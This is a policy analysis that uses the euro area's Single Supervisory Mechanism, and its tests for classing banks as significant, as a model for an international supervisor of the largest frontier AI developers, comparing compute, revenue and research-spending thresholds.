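# Supervising the Largest AI Developers Internationally on the Model of Euro Area Bank Supervision

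## How euro area bank supervision is divided, and the question for AI

The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), which began work in November 2014, supervises banks in the euro area. It consists of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national bank supervisors of the 21 participating states. The ECB directly supervises the largest and most important banks, the national authorities supervise the far more numerous others, and the ECB is responsible for how the whole system works. Some writers on artificial intelligence now look to bank supervision as a model for governing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The question is whether states could divide the supervision of those companies similarly, with an international supervisor for the largest and national authorities for the rest, and what the SSM's record suggests about the result.

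### Rules, licences and supervision

Public authorities have several powers over banks, and only some of them moved to the ECB. Rule-making sets requirements in advance for all banks, such as how much capital (shareholders' money and retained profit, which absorbs losses first) a bank must hold against its loans. In the EU, the legislature does most of this. The resulting single rulebook consists mainly of the Capital Requirements Regulation and Directive and of directives on failing banks and deposit insurance, according to *European banking supervision, the role of stress test. Some brief considerations* (2016). Above the EU level, central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree common standards in the Basel Committee. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that the committee sets standards while supervision remains largely a national job.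 International rule-making for banks is therefore ordinary, but the SSM is unusual because it moved supervision itself above the state.

Licensing is the power to decide whether a firm may operate as a bank and to withdraw that permission. The ECB makes these decisions for every bank in the system, large or small, although firms apply through their national supervisor, according to the ECB's *LSI supervision report 2024* (LSIs are "less significant institutions", the smaller banks).

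Supervision follows licensing. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines it as information gathering combined with discretionary authority, and traces both to the oversight of banks. Discretion distinguishes supervision from the enforcement of rules, which set the same minimum for everyone. A supervisor can examine one bank's loans, models and managers and decide that it needs more capital than the minimum.

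The SSM's work is prudential, meaning that it checks whether banks are sound enough to absorb losses and repay their depositors. Other authorities handle consumer protection and efforts against money laundering. Off site, supervisors read a bank's reports, meet its managers and run stress tests, which estimate how much capital would remain after a severe downturn. The 2025 test covered 96 banks. On site, inspectors examine the bank's books and controls. According to the ECB's annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026), 163 on-site inspections of significant banks began in 2025, along with 77 investigations of the internal models that banks use to calculate their own capital needs. The model investigations produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them of high severity.

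Supervisors use all this in a regular review that gives each bank a score and a capital requirement. For 2025, the median extra requirement was 2.3% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily), and total requirements and guidance averaged 15.6%. Supervisors also issue measures, which tell a bank what to fix. The ECB counts both binding requirements and non-binding recommendations as measures, so the number of measures is a poor guide to how often supervisors compel a bank to act.

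Supervisors can go beyond recommendations. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a series of steps that starts with a question, followed by a warning and then an order. Later steps include freezing a product, blocking a dividend or demanding more capital, and the last is withdrawing the licence. They also give a cautionary example from Switzerland, which is outside the SSM. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years, but it never withdrew the bank's licence, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Any proposal to use these steps for AI has to explain who would take them.

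### Why the euro area moved supervision up

Until 2014 each euro area state supervised its own banks, although the banks shared a currency and lent freely across borders. In 2024 an ECB official recalled that supervision had been fragmented, and that supervisors often ignored cross-border risks and could not compare a bank with its peers abroad. In response to the 2008 financial crisis, a group of experts under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, reported on the failures of supervision. In 2011 the EU set up a system to coordinate the national supervisors but left them responsible for individual banks. The preamble to the later SSM Regulation, reproduced on the legal website Lexploria, says that the power to supervise banks was still mostly national and that the crisis had shown coordination alone was not enough.

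The tie between weak banks and weak governments made the matter urgent. Banks held large amounts of their own government's bonds, so they lost money when investors began to doubt the government and the bonds fell in value. Governments in turn backed their banks, and a bank rescue added to public debt, which gave investors more reason to doubt the government and pushed its bonds down again. Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008 and needed rescue loans two years later. In Greece, the government's debt problems spread to the banks, and the 2012 write-down of government bonds caused heavy losses at the banks that owned them.

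National supervision made this worse, or at least gave outsiders little confidence that it helped. A supervisor that uncovered a large loss might leave its own government to pay for it, which gave the supervisor a motive for forbearance, or not acting on a known problem. States with sounder finances did not want to put shared money into banks they could not examine. At the euro summit of 28–29 June 2012, weeks after Spain had asked for European loans to repair its banks, the leaders agreed that the European Commission would propose a single supervisor and that, once it was working, the euro area's rescue fund could put capital into banks directly. Governments gave up supervision in return for the prospect of shared money. An agreement on AI would need some comparable return, and it is not obvious what that would be.

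The Commission published its proposal in September 2012. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, doubted that the ECB could monitor 6,000 banks. Olli Rehn, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that national bodies would go on monitoring most of them while the ECB took ultimate responsibility, which is broadly the present arrangement. The European Parliament voted for the law on 12 September 2013, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it on 15 October. Before taking over, the ECB spent a year assessing 130 banks that held 82% of the euro area's banking assets. It found that 25 of them had been short of capital at the end of 2013, by almost €25 billion in total, and that 12 had made up the gap by the time the results came out in October 2014. The ECB dates the launch of the SSM to 4 November 2014.

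### The split and its present size

The ECB directly supervises banks that meet the legal criteria for significance, through joint supervisory teams of ECB and national staff. National authorities supervise the less significant banks under ECB oversight. The ECB can take over direct supervision of a less significant bank if it finds this necessary to keep standards consistently high.

From 1 January 2026 the upper tier held 112 banking groups made up of 820 entities, according to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025). The number changes with mergers and reclassifications, and a later version of the ECB's *List of supervised banks* gives 110. The lower tier had 1,828 banks at group level in the third quarter of 2025, with about 15% of banking assets. The upper tier therefore has fewer than 6% of the groups but about 85% of the assets, which makes the division practical.

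The lower tier is also uneven. Germany and Austria have 77% of its banks. Less significant banks hold more than a third of domestic banking assets in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Malta, but only 1.5% in France, so under the same law German supervisors have a great deal of direct work and French supervisors have very little. The tier has shrunk throughout the life of the SSM, from more than 3,100 banks at the end of 2014, mainly because small savings and cooperative banks merged. At the end of 2023, the average less significant bank had assets of about €2.5 billion, compared with €242.5 billion for the average significant bank.

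The ECB's publications for 2025 give two different totals for the lower tier. Its *Significance Assessment* counts 2,139 less significant banks, 311 more than the annual report, and does not explain the method. The most likely reason is that the two define a single bank differently. The annual report counts at the highest level of consolidation, so a parent and everything it controls are one entry, and the ECB's statistics on this sector usually leave out branches, as well as clearing houses and securities depositories that hold a banking licence. The *Significance Assessment* accompanies the published list of supervised entities, which legally include holding companies and branches of banks from outside the system. In the July 2023 list, for example, the Belgian group KBC was one significant group but eight entities, a holding company and seven banks in four countries. Timing explains little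 of the gap, since the group-level count fell by only 36 in the first nine months of 2025.

### The companies in question

Anyone who copied the split for AI would also have to decide whether rules should attach to a model, a use of it or the company behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank supervisors already work this way, examining the whole bank rather than each loan.

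A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. Because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, many definitions rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would cover any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred trillion trillion operations. ARI intends this to cover only "a handful" of well-resourced firms, where it sees the main risks. Others would use the company's finances instead of compute, or a mixture. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the choice of threshold as a perennial problem in which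 every option has drawbacks.

These companies are now subject to a mix of public rules and voluntary commitments. EU duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises those models, while national authorities do other parts of the work, according to the think tank interface. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions another transparency law in Illinois. Most of the leading companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members but has no statutory authority or government oversight, according to another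 Lawfare article. The policies of the United States, China and Britain, covered in a later section, determine how far any of this could move to an international body.

The closest published proposal covers only the EU. In *Guardians of the Digital Frontier*, Pavlidis (2024) compares three designs: common rules with purely national supervision, national supervision with an advisory EU board, and a new EU agency that supervises some firms directly. Pavlidis chooses the agency, with the ECB as the example, because uneven national supervision would undo the benefit of common rules. The agency would supervise the "high-risk entities", and national authorities would keep certain firms and activities. The SSM, however, divides banks mostly by size and economic weight, and in 2024 national authorities still supervised 96 less significant banks that the ECB listed as high-risk. A split by risk would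 be harder to administer, since a firm's risk changes faster than its size and is easier to dispute.

Other writers draw on bank supervision without its division between the ECB and national authorities. Anthropic has cited bank supervision as a model for placing outside evaluators in its own offices, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that such evaluators would lack independent pay, a series of escalating steps and the power to act. Amodei elsewhere prefers the example of aviation regulation, with new AI models required to pass technical tests as aircraft are. Nobody appears to have published a plan for an international AI supervisor modelled on the ECB, so the case for one has to be put together from separate arguments.

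### Six premises

The case for copying the euro area's division of supervision assumes that supervision suits AI at all. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is justified only when no other kind of regulation can do the job, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. It concludes that frontier developers meet this test. A shorter GovAI paper considers the main worries, including that sharing information would create security weaknesses and that officials would use their discretion arbitrarily, and finds none of them decisive. Readers who disagree will also reject an international supervisor. Even if supervision does suit AI, the case for copying the euro area's division needs six further premises.

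1. A few developers create most of the risk from AI that crosses borders.
2. A workable test can pick those developers out.
3. A central body can answer for the remaining firms without supervising them day to day, and can take over a firm that the test has put in the wrong tier.
4. The central body can get the staff and the information that it needs.
5. It would be stricter than the states where the developers have their headquarters (their home states).
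6. Those home states would agree to it.

A failure in one of these premises would do more damage than a failure in another. If small firms can create risks as large as the leaders do, the upper tier covers the wrong firms, and better staffing will not help. The banking analogy is somewhat reassuring, since 112 groups hold 85% of bank assets. But assets can be measured, whereas the harm an AI developer can do abroad has no agreed unit, and ARI assumes in its blueprint, without measuring it, that risk is concentrated in a handful of firms. A crude test of significance is less serious because a takeover power exists to correct such faults, so the second premise can be partly false as long as the third holds.

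The main argument for an international supervisor is that it could be stricter than national ones. The euro crisis gave grounds to suspect that national supervisors would go easy on their own banks, and a home state that regards its AI companies as national assets might have a similar motive. The ECB official who recalled the old system also complained of blind spots and of standards that differed from country to country. A supervisor overseeing several leading developers could compare their practices, even if it were no stricter than their home states. That is a weaker argument, though, and it might justify only shared inspections, without a transfer of authority.

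The comparison with banking is weakest on agreement among home states. The governments that met in June 2012 already shared a currency, a central bank, a legislature and a court, and a crisis was costing them money every week. The same ECB official thought that the SSM "can serve as a model for other policy areas" in need of more integration, but the setting was European. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers the higher forms of global agreement on AI unlikely. They answer that rivals have checked each other before, and cite the 1987 arrangement under which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites. That example supports a more modest scheme than the one at issue, because mutual inspection falls far short of a common supervisor with power over both sides' companies.

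The following sections test the six premises against the banking record, starting with the rules the ECB uses to decide whether a bank is significant.

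## How a bank is classed as significant

The ECB directly supervises any bank that meets one of six tests in Article 6(4) of the SSM Regulation (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013*, 2013). Four of the tests are factual: total assets, assets relative to national GDP, a request for rescue money, and a place among a state's three largest banks. The ECB has discretion over the other two, which are importance to a national economy and cross-border business. A bank that meets a test "shall not be considered less significant" unless particular circumstances justify it, so anyone who wants the bank to stay with its national authority has to make the case. The ECB set out the detailed method in its Framework Regulation of 2014.

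### The six tests

A bank passes the size test if its total assets exceed €30 billion. The ECB takes the figure from the year-end balance sheet that the bank files with its supervisors, and uses audited accounts only if that figure is unavailable.

The GDP test is for banks that are large by the standards of a small country. A bank meets it if its assets are at least 20% of its home state's GDP, as published by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and total at least €5 billion. The €5 billion minimum excludes small banks in very small economies.

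A national authority can also notify the ECB that it considers a bank important to the domestic economy. The ECB then examines the bank, including its balance sheet, and decides whether to class it as significant. It considers how much particular industries rely on the bank, how closely the bank is tied to the wider economy, whether other firms could replace it, and how complex it is. None of these factors has a numerical threshold.

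The ECB may, but need not, class a banking group as significant on the basis of its cross-border business if the group meets three conditions. The parent must own subsidiary banks in at least two other participating states, the group must have more than €5 billion in assets, and more than 20% of its assets or liabilities must be with parties in participating states other than its home state. Loans to borrowers in London or New York do not count towards the 20%, and a group that operates abroad only through branches cannot meet the test.

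A bank comes under the ECB's direct supervision, along with every other bank in its group, from the day its government requests direct help for it from the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund. This rule puts into law the 2012 agreement to share supervision in exchange for shared rescue money. It does not cover money that the fund lends to a government for its banks, but the ECB may treat such indirect help as a reason to take over a bank's supervision.

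The ECB also supervises the three most significant banks in each participating state, ranked by total assets. It checks the ranking by 1 October every year. A subsidiary of a foreign group can be one of the three. For example, when Eurobank Cyprus lost its licence in September 2025, Alpha Bank Cyprus became one of the three largest banks in Cyprus, according to the ECB. Alpha's Greek parent was already a significant bank, so its Cypriot subsidiary kept the same supervisor.

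Suppose a bank has total assets of €9 billion and its home state has a GDP of €40 billion.

| Test | Condition | The invented bank | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Assets above €30 billion | €9 billion | No |
| Share of GDP | At least 20% of GDP and at least €5 billion | 22.5% and €9 billion | Yes |
| National importance | National authority notifies, ECB confirms | No notification | No |
| Cross-border business | Subsidiary banks in two or more other participating states, assets above €5 billion, and more than 20% of assets or liabilities across borders | One subsidiary bank abroad, 12% of assets and 9% of liabilities | No |
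| Rescue aid | Direct ESM help requested or received | None | No |
| Top three | Among the state's three largest banks | Fourth largest | No |

A bank with assets of €9 billion in a state with a GDP of €40 billion comes under the ECB's direct supervision because its assets equal 22.5% of GDP, above the 20% threshold. In a state with a GDP of €60 billion, the same bank's share would be 15%, and it would stay with its national authority. If the bank and the economy were both half as large as in the first case, the share would still be 22.5%, but the bank's assets of €4.5 billion would fall below the €5 billion minimum for this test.

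### Groups and exceptions

The ECB measures whole groups, including their subsidiaries and branches outside the participating states. If a group's total passes a test for significance, the ECB supervises every bank of the group in the participating states. In the ECB's list for July 2023, for example, Spain's Banco de Crédito Social Cooperativo, which heads the Cajamar group, had between €50 billion and €75 billion in assets, and 17 small rural cooperative banks came under ECB supervision with it.

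Germany's savings banks support each other through a joint protection scheme, but no parent company controls them all. The ECB therefore measures them separately, and nearly all of them fall below €30 billion in assets. Two networks of small lenders can be in different tiers if only one has a parent that consolidates its members' accounts.

For the GDP test, the ECB compares a group's worldwide assets with the GDP of its home state alone. A bank that runs a Europe-wide business from a small state can therefore pass the test even if the people who live there hardly use it.

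A bank that meets a test can remain under national supervision if "particular circumstances" make ECB supervision inappropriate. The ECB must interpret the phrase strictly and decide case by case, not for whole categories of bank. It must also publish the names of these banks and review each exception at least once a year. The ECB's *Assessing the significance of banks*, a guide for the public, gives the example of a bank that meets a test but is so small that its national authority is better placed to supervise it.

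In September 2025 the exception covered five entities. Three belonged to Euroclear, which settles securities trades, and the others were a German and a French clearing house. Their balance sheets are large mainly because they hold cash and collateral for their users, so total assets are a poor measure of the risk they take. An ordinary lender is unlikely to qualify. L-Bank, a German development bank, argued in the EU courts that national supervision was sufficient in its case, and lost.

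### Moving up and down

A bank can enter the upper tier within months, but it usually needs years to leave. The ECB reviews all banks each year between June and the autumn, using figures for the end of the previous year. Banks that newly meet a test normally move to the upper tier the following January. The bank and its national authority may comment in writing before the ECB decides. The ECB must take over direct supervision within 12 months of notifying the bank of its new status.

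To leave the ECB's direct supervision, a bank must meet none of the significance criteria for three consecutive calendar years. Permanent tsb, an Irish bank, left under this rule after the 2018 review. According to the ECB's *Annual assessment of significance brings number of banks directly supervised* (2017), two banks had done so a year earlier. One of them, the Austrian cooperative group Raiffeisen-Holding Niederösterreich-Wien, was back under direct supervision by September 2025.

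A single year above a threshold restarts the three-year count. LHV Group of Estonia had begun its three years below the thresholds, but at the end of 2024 its assets again reached 20% of Estonian GDP, so the ECB kept it classed as significant. If the invented bank's assets stayed at €9 billion while GDP rose to €46 billion, its assets would fall to 19.6% of GDP and its three years would begin. If its assets then grew to €9.4 billion in the third year, they would be 20.4% of GDP and the bank would have to start again.

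The Council of the European Union required that a bank's status change only because of "substantial and non-transitory" changes in its circumstances. Without the three-year rule, a bank with assets close to €30 billion might change supervisors every year, and each time the two authorities would have to decide which of them finishes the open cases. A drawback of the rule is that the ECB spends staff time on banks that no longer meet any test.

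Mergers, sales and closures are exempt from the wait. On 28 July 2025 the Spanish group Unicaja sold a small subsidiary, Banco Europeo de Finanzas, to a bank in Andorra. The subsidiary had been significant only because it belonged to Unicaja, and the Spanish supervisor took over its supervision on 23 November. Purchases can bring a firm under direct ECB supervision just as quickly. According to the ECB's *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update* (2026), the ECB began directly supervising CREDITAS B.V. on 11 June 2026 because the company had bought control of MDB Group, a significant bank in Malta.

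Two kinds of bank leave direct ECB supervision under different rules. A bank that received direct aid from the ESM stays for at least three years after the aid has ended or the bank has repaid it. A bank whose supervision the ECB has taken over has no fixed period and leaves when the ECB judges that direct supervision is no longer necessary.

### The 2025 reclassifications

The 2025 review moved no bank between tiers, but the ECB changed the legal ground on which it supervises five banks. One is RBS Holdings, the Dutch arm of the British bank NatWest, which the ECB had supervised using its power to take over from national authorities. RBS Holdings' assets had passed €30 billion by the end of 2024, so it now qualifies by size.

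Revolut Holdings Europe, the Lithuanian company through which the banking app Revolut runs its EU business, also came under direct ECB supervision through the takeover power and now passes the GDP test. Wikipedia's *List of banks in Lithuania* gives Revolut's assets there as €12.1 billion at the end of 2023. That was well above the €5 billion floor, so the requirement it had not met was the 20% share of GDP. Most of Revolut's customers live outside Lithuania, so its size relative to Lithuanian GDP clearly overstates its role in the country's economy.

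Neither bank changed supervisor, but leaving direct ECB supervision became harder for both. The ECB can end a takeover of supervision as soon as it sees no further need for it, whereas a bank classed as significant by size or by share of GDP must stay below the thresholds for three years before it can leave.

The ECB's basis for supervising Artea, another Lithuanian bank, changed in the opposite direction, from the top-three test to the takeover power. Artea, then called Šiaulių bankas, came under ECB supervision in 2020 as the third largest bank in Lithuania. By the end of 2023, according to Wikipedia, it had €4.6 billion in assets and ranked fourth, behind Swedbank, SEB and Revolut. It did not need to shrink to lose its place, because Revolut had grown past it. The ECB's notice gives the legal article but no reasons. Most likely, Artea had been outside the top three for long enough to no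 longer qualify under that test. The ECB could have returned supervision to the Lithuanian central bank but chose to keep it.

The remaining two, MDB Group in Malta and OTP Luxembourg, whose banking business is in Slovenia, moved from the top-three test to the GDP test, so their status no longer depends on how fast their rivals grow.

### How many banks each test brings in

Most significant banks are classed that way because of their size. At the end of 2025, 94 of the 111 significant groups in the ECB's *Supervisory Banking Statistics for significant institutions* (2026) had at least €30 billion in assets. The number that legally qualify by size may differ slightly, because a bank that has recently shrunk below that threshold still qualifies by size during the three-year wait before it can be reclassified. The 17 smaller groups earned 1.2% of the total operating income of significant groups.

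The other tests matter mainly in small states. The ECB publishes the legal ground for classing each bank as significant. In its July 2023 list, all 47 groups under Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Greece and Spain qualified by size. All three Estonian groups qualified by their share of GDP, and the only Bulgarian group qualified as one of its country's three largest banks. After the 2025 review, Revolut, MDB, OTP Luxembourg and LHV were all classed as significant because of their share of GDP.

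Croatia and Slovakia have no significant group of their own, but the ECB still supervises banks there that belong to foreign groups, such as ČSOB in Slovakia, which is owned by Belgium's KBC. The small-state tests therefore add little to the share of banking assets under the ECB. But they give the ECB direct knowledge of banking in almost every participating state and extend direct supervision to banks in small states as well as large ones.

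### Where the €30 billion came from

The threshold came from a political bargain in December 2012. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, shared Merkel's doubt that the ECB could supervise every bank. Finland and Austria wanted national authorities to keep sole power over smaller banks, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. France, Spain and Portugal warned against a two-speed system.

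Agence Europe's *Bank supervision details firm up* (2012) describes how Cyprus, which chaired the talks, proposed €30 billion as a compromise. The ECB, the future supervisor, knew its resources were limited and had asked for a threshold of €50 billion to €60 billion, which would have given it fewer banks to supervise. It accepted €30 billion as similar to the American threshold of $50 billion, although $50 billion was then worth about €39 billion.

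The Global Treasurer's *EU Hammers Out Deal on Bank Regulation* (2012) attributes the scope of the finance ministers' agreement to a compromise between France and Germany, and estimates that it would cover about 200 banks. Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, told members of the European Parliament that the number would be around 150, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2012). The ECB later counted about 120.

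Some of the other tests changed during the negotiations. The Cypriot draft automatically covered any bank with subsidiaries or branches in at least three participating states. The final law lets the ECB decide whether to include such banks, and it counts only subsidiaries. The draft also guaranteed the ECB only two banks in each state, which the agreement of 13 December raised to three (Schäfer 2013, *Banking Supervision in the Eurozone*). Neither the draft nor Schäfer's list of the criteria includes the €5 billion floor, so the negotiators probably added it later.

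Observers at the time attributed the exclusion of small banks to the influence of German savings banks. The German broadcaster DW reported that the exclusion resulted from German pressure, and quoted Guy Verhofstadt, leader of the liberals in the European Parliament, who objected that a banking union could not work if the ECB was responsible for only 150 banks. The Brussels think tank Bruegel called the exclusion "not really justifiable from a technical or analytical perspective" but arguably unavoidable, given Germany's central role and the political influence of its savings banks.

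This explains why there had to be a threshold better than it explains why the threshold was €30 billion. A threshold of €50 billion would have protected the savings banks just as well, and the largest of them, in Hamburg, was above €30 billion anyway. The €30 billion figure seems to have been a midpoint between what different governments wanted, with the American rule as a convenient comparison.

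### What size measures, and staying below the threshold

Total assets are a rough measure of how much damage a bank's failure could do, but not of how likely the bank is to fail, because €30 billion of government bonds counts the same as €30 billion of risky property loans. The legislators recognised this measure's limits. They wrote in recital 16 of the regulation's preamble that smaller banks could also threaten financial stability, and for that reason they gave the ECB responsibilities for all banks. Later failures of small banks showed that this concern was justified.

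The exact threshold has little effect on the share of banking assets the ECB supervises. The ECB had estimated that banks with more than €40 billion held 70% of euro area banking assets, and Bruegel expected a €30 billion threshold to raise the share to between 75% and 85%. At the end of 2025 the 20 largest significant groups held about three-quarters of all significant groups' assets. Another 46 groups, with between €30 billion and €100 billion each, together earned about a tenth of the upper tier's operating income. A somewhat higher threshold would have returned many banks, but only a small part of the system's assets, to national authorities.

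Inflation has also made the €30 billion threshold stricter, since the figure has stayed the same while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly 30% between 2012 and 2025. The GDP test, by contrast, adjusts as economies grow. In 2018, the US Congress raised its own threshold, which the ECB had cited, from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

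Any fixed threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it, and there is American evidence that banks do. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and more on those above $50 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks close to these thresholds grew more slowly after the act than comparable banks. This evidence applies only partly to the euro area, because crossing an American threshold brought new requirements, whereas crossing €30 billion mainly changes who supervises the bank.

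The euro area's rules also make avoidance less rewarding. Before taking over a bank's supervision, the ECB considers, among other factors, whether the bank is close to meeting a test for significance, so a bank that holds its assets at €29 billion may come under direct supervision anyway. Under the three-year rule, a bank that has crossed the threshold gains little by shrinking for a year, but a bank still below it has more reason to stay there, because a single year above means at least three more under the ECB. Few banks are near the threshold (one with €25 billion in assets is about ten times the size of the average less significant bank), so avoidance would be hard to detect in the statistics.

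## Which AI developers would count as significant

People in industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate class, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, but they define the class differently. The ECB can rank banks by total assets because all banks prepare balance sheets under similar accounting rules. AI developers publish no comparable figure, so lawmakers and researchers use substitutes: training compute, revenue or research spending, results in capability tests, the number of users, or a risk score that combines several factors. Rankings of the same companies differ greatly depending on which measure is used.

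### Models and companies

The ECB classifies whole banking groups as significant, but most AI rules classify individual models. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral make models that come under the Act, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

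California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A supervisor would have fewer cases if it classed companies, rather than individual models, as significant. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models, up to mid-2025, that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. Classing by model would have created eight separate cases at OpenAI instead of one, some of them for models the company had already replaced.

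Classifying companies rather than models also covers risks that don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a valuable training method so badly that a foreign state steals it. In another of their examples, a developer has a very capable autonomous system without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, and the danger comes from combining them. Rules for models also have to define a new model, which is hard when companies constantly retrain, adjust and combine their models. Pranav Mehta notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the EU's rules mostly don't cover tools a developer builds only for its own staff, although companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

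A company test needs a rule about where the company ends, because a developer could divide its research among several legal entities and keep each one under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this before, for instance through the common control tests of banking regulation, and that an attempt would be obvious because few firms could credibly claim to be at the frontier. A group in which AI is a small part is a harder case. An international supervisor would have no reason to inspect Amazon's warehouses, so a workable rule would measure the whole group but supervise only the parts that train, store or run advanced models.

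### Training compute

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the case for using training compute to decide which developers are significant. Among models of the same type, more training compute usually means more capability, and regulators can define and verify compute fairly easily. Because the largest training runs are expensive, a compute threshold excludes small developers automatically. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that such a threshold can also trigger an audit before training begins.

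Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also do better when given more computing time to work on an answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on compute will weaken if developers no longer get ahead by enlarging pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

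Developers could also exploit the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that lawmakers would have to settle, such as whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute used in a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after its release, it is unclear when its training ends. Two states could answer these questions differently, and the same model would be in scope in one but not in the other. A single international supervisor could at least settle them once.

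Outsiders can do little to check a developer's compute figure. When a company publishes too little to calculate it directly, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. In trials on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but an error of that size could mean the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, above California's threshold. The supervisor would need the developer's own records, as a bank supervisor needs the bank's books.

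### How fast a fixed compute threshold fills up

Inflation lowers the real value of the banks' €30 billion threshold only slowly, but the compute behind AI models has grown four- or fivefold every year over the past decade, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). To forecast how many models will cross various thresholds, they project the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They then divide that share between large and small models in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. The table gives their median results, with the range covering 90% of their simulations in brackets.

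| Models counted | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| That year's models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell inside its ranges, although those ranges were wide. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method, based on investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year, and gives a similar figure of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios give 10 and 80. By 2030 the cautious, middle and aggressive scenarios give 61, 235 and 528. Epoch counts a model and its later retrained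 versions as one, so a regulator that counted versions separately would count more models.

Compute thresholds quickly go out of date, and so do descriptions of the frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed the frontier at 10^25 FLOP and treated 10^26 as beyond it. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

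The EU already has this problem. The European Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the EU's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Some of the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026 are outside the EU AI Act, for example because their developers offer them only in China. If the Act covered half of them, the unit would have about one staff member per model.

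The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. France and Germany pressed it to do so to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision together with a procedure for rebutting the presumption, which would resemble the "particular circumstances" exception for banks. In an internal note, the Commission listed the threshold review among its priorities for 2026 and postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change. An international supervisor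 with many more member governments would probably be slower still, unless its founding agreement contained a formula for updating the threshold.

### Revenue and research spending

Revenue indicates how easily a company can bear the cost of supervision, which is presumably why California uses it only as a second filter. It is a poor guide to risk, because a revenue threshold alone would include any large retailer that trained a modest model and exclude a laboratory with billions from investors but no customers.

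Research spending is a more suitable measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample clause that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. This test would ignore a retailer's sales and include a laboratory that spends enough but has no customers. Because it counts planned spending, a supervisor could start work before the model is built. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and they present the $1 billion threshold only as an illustration.

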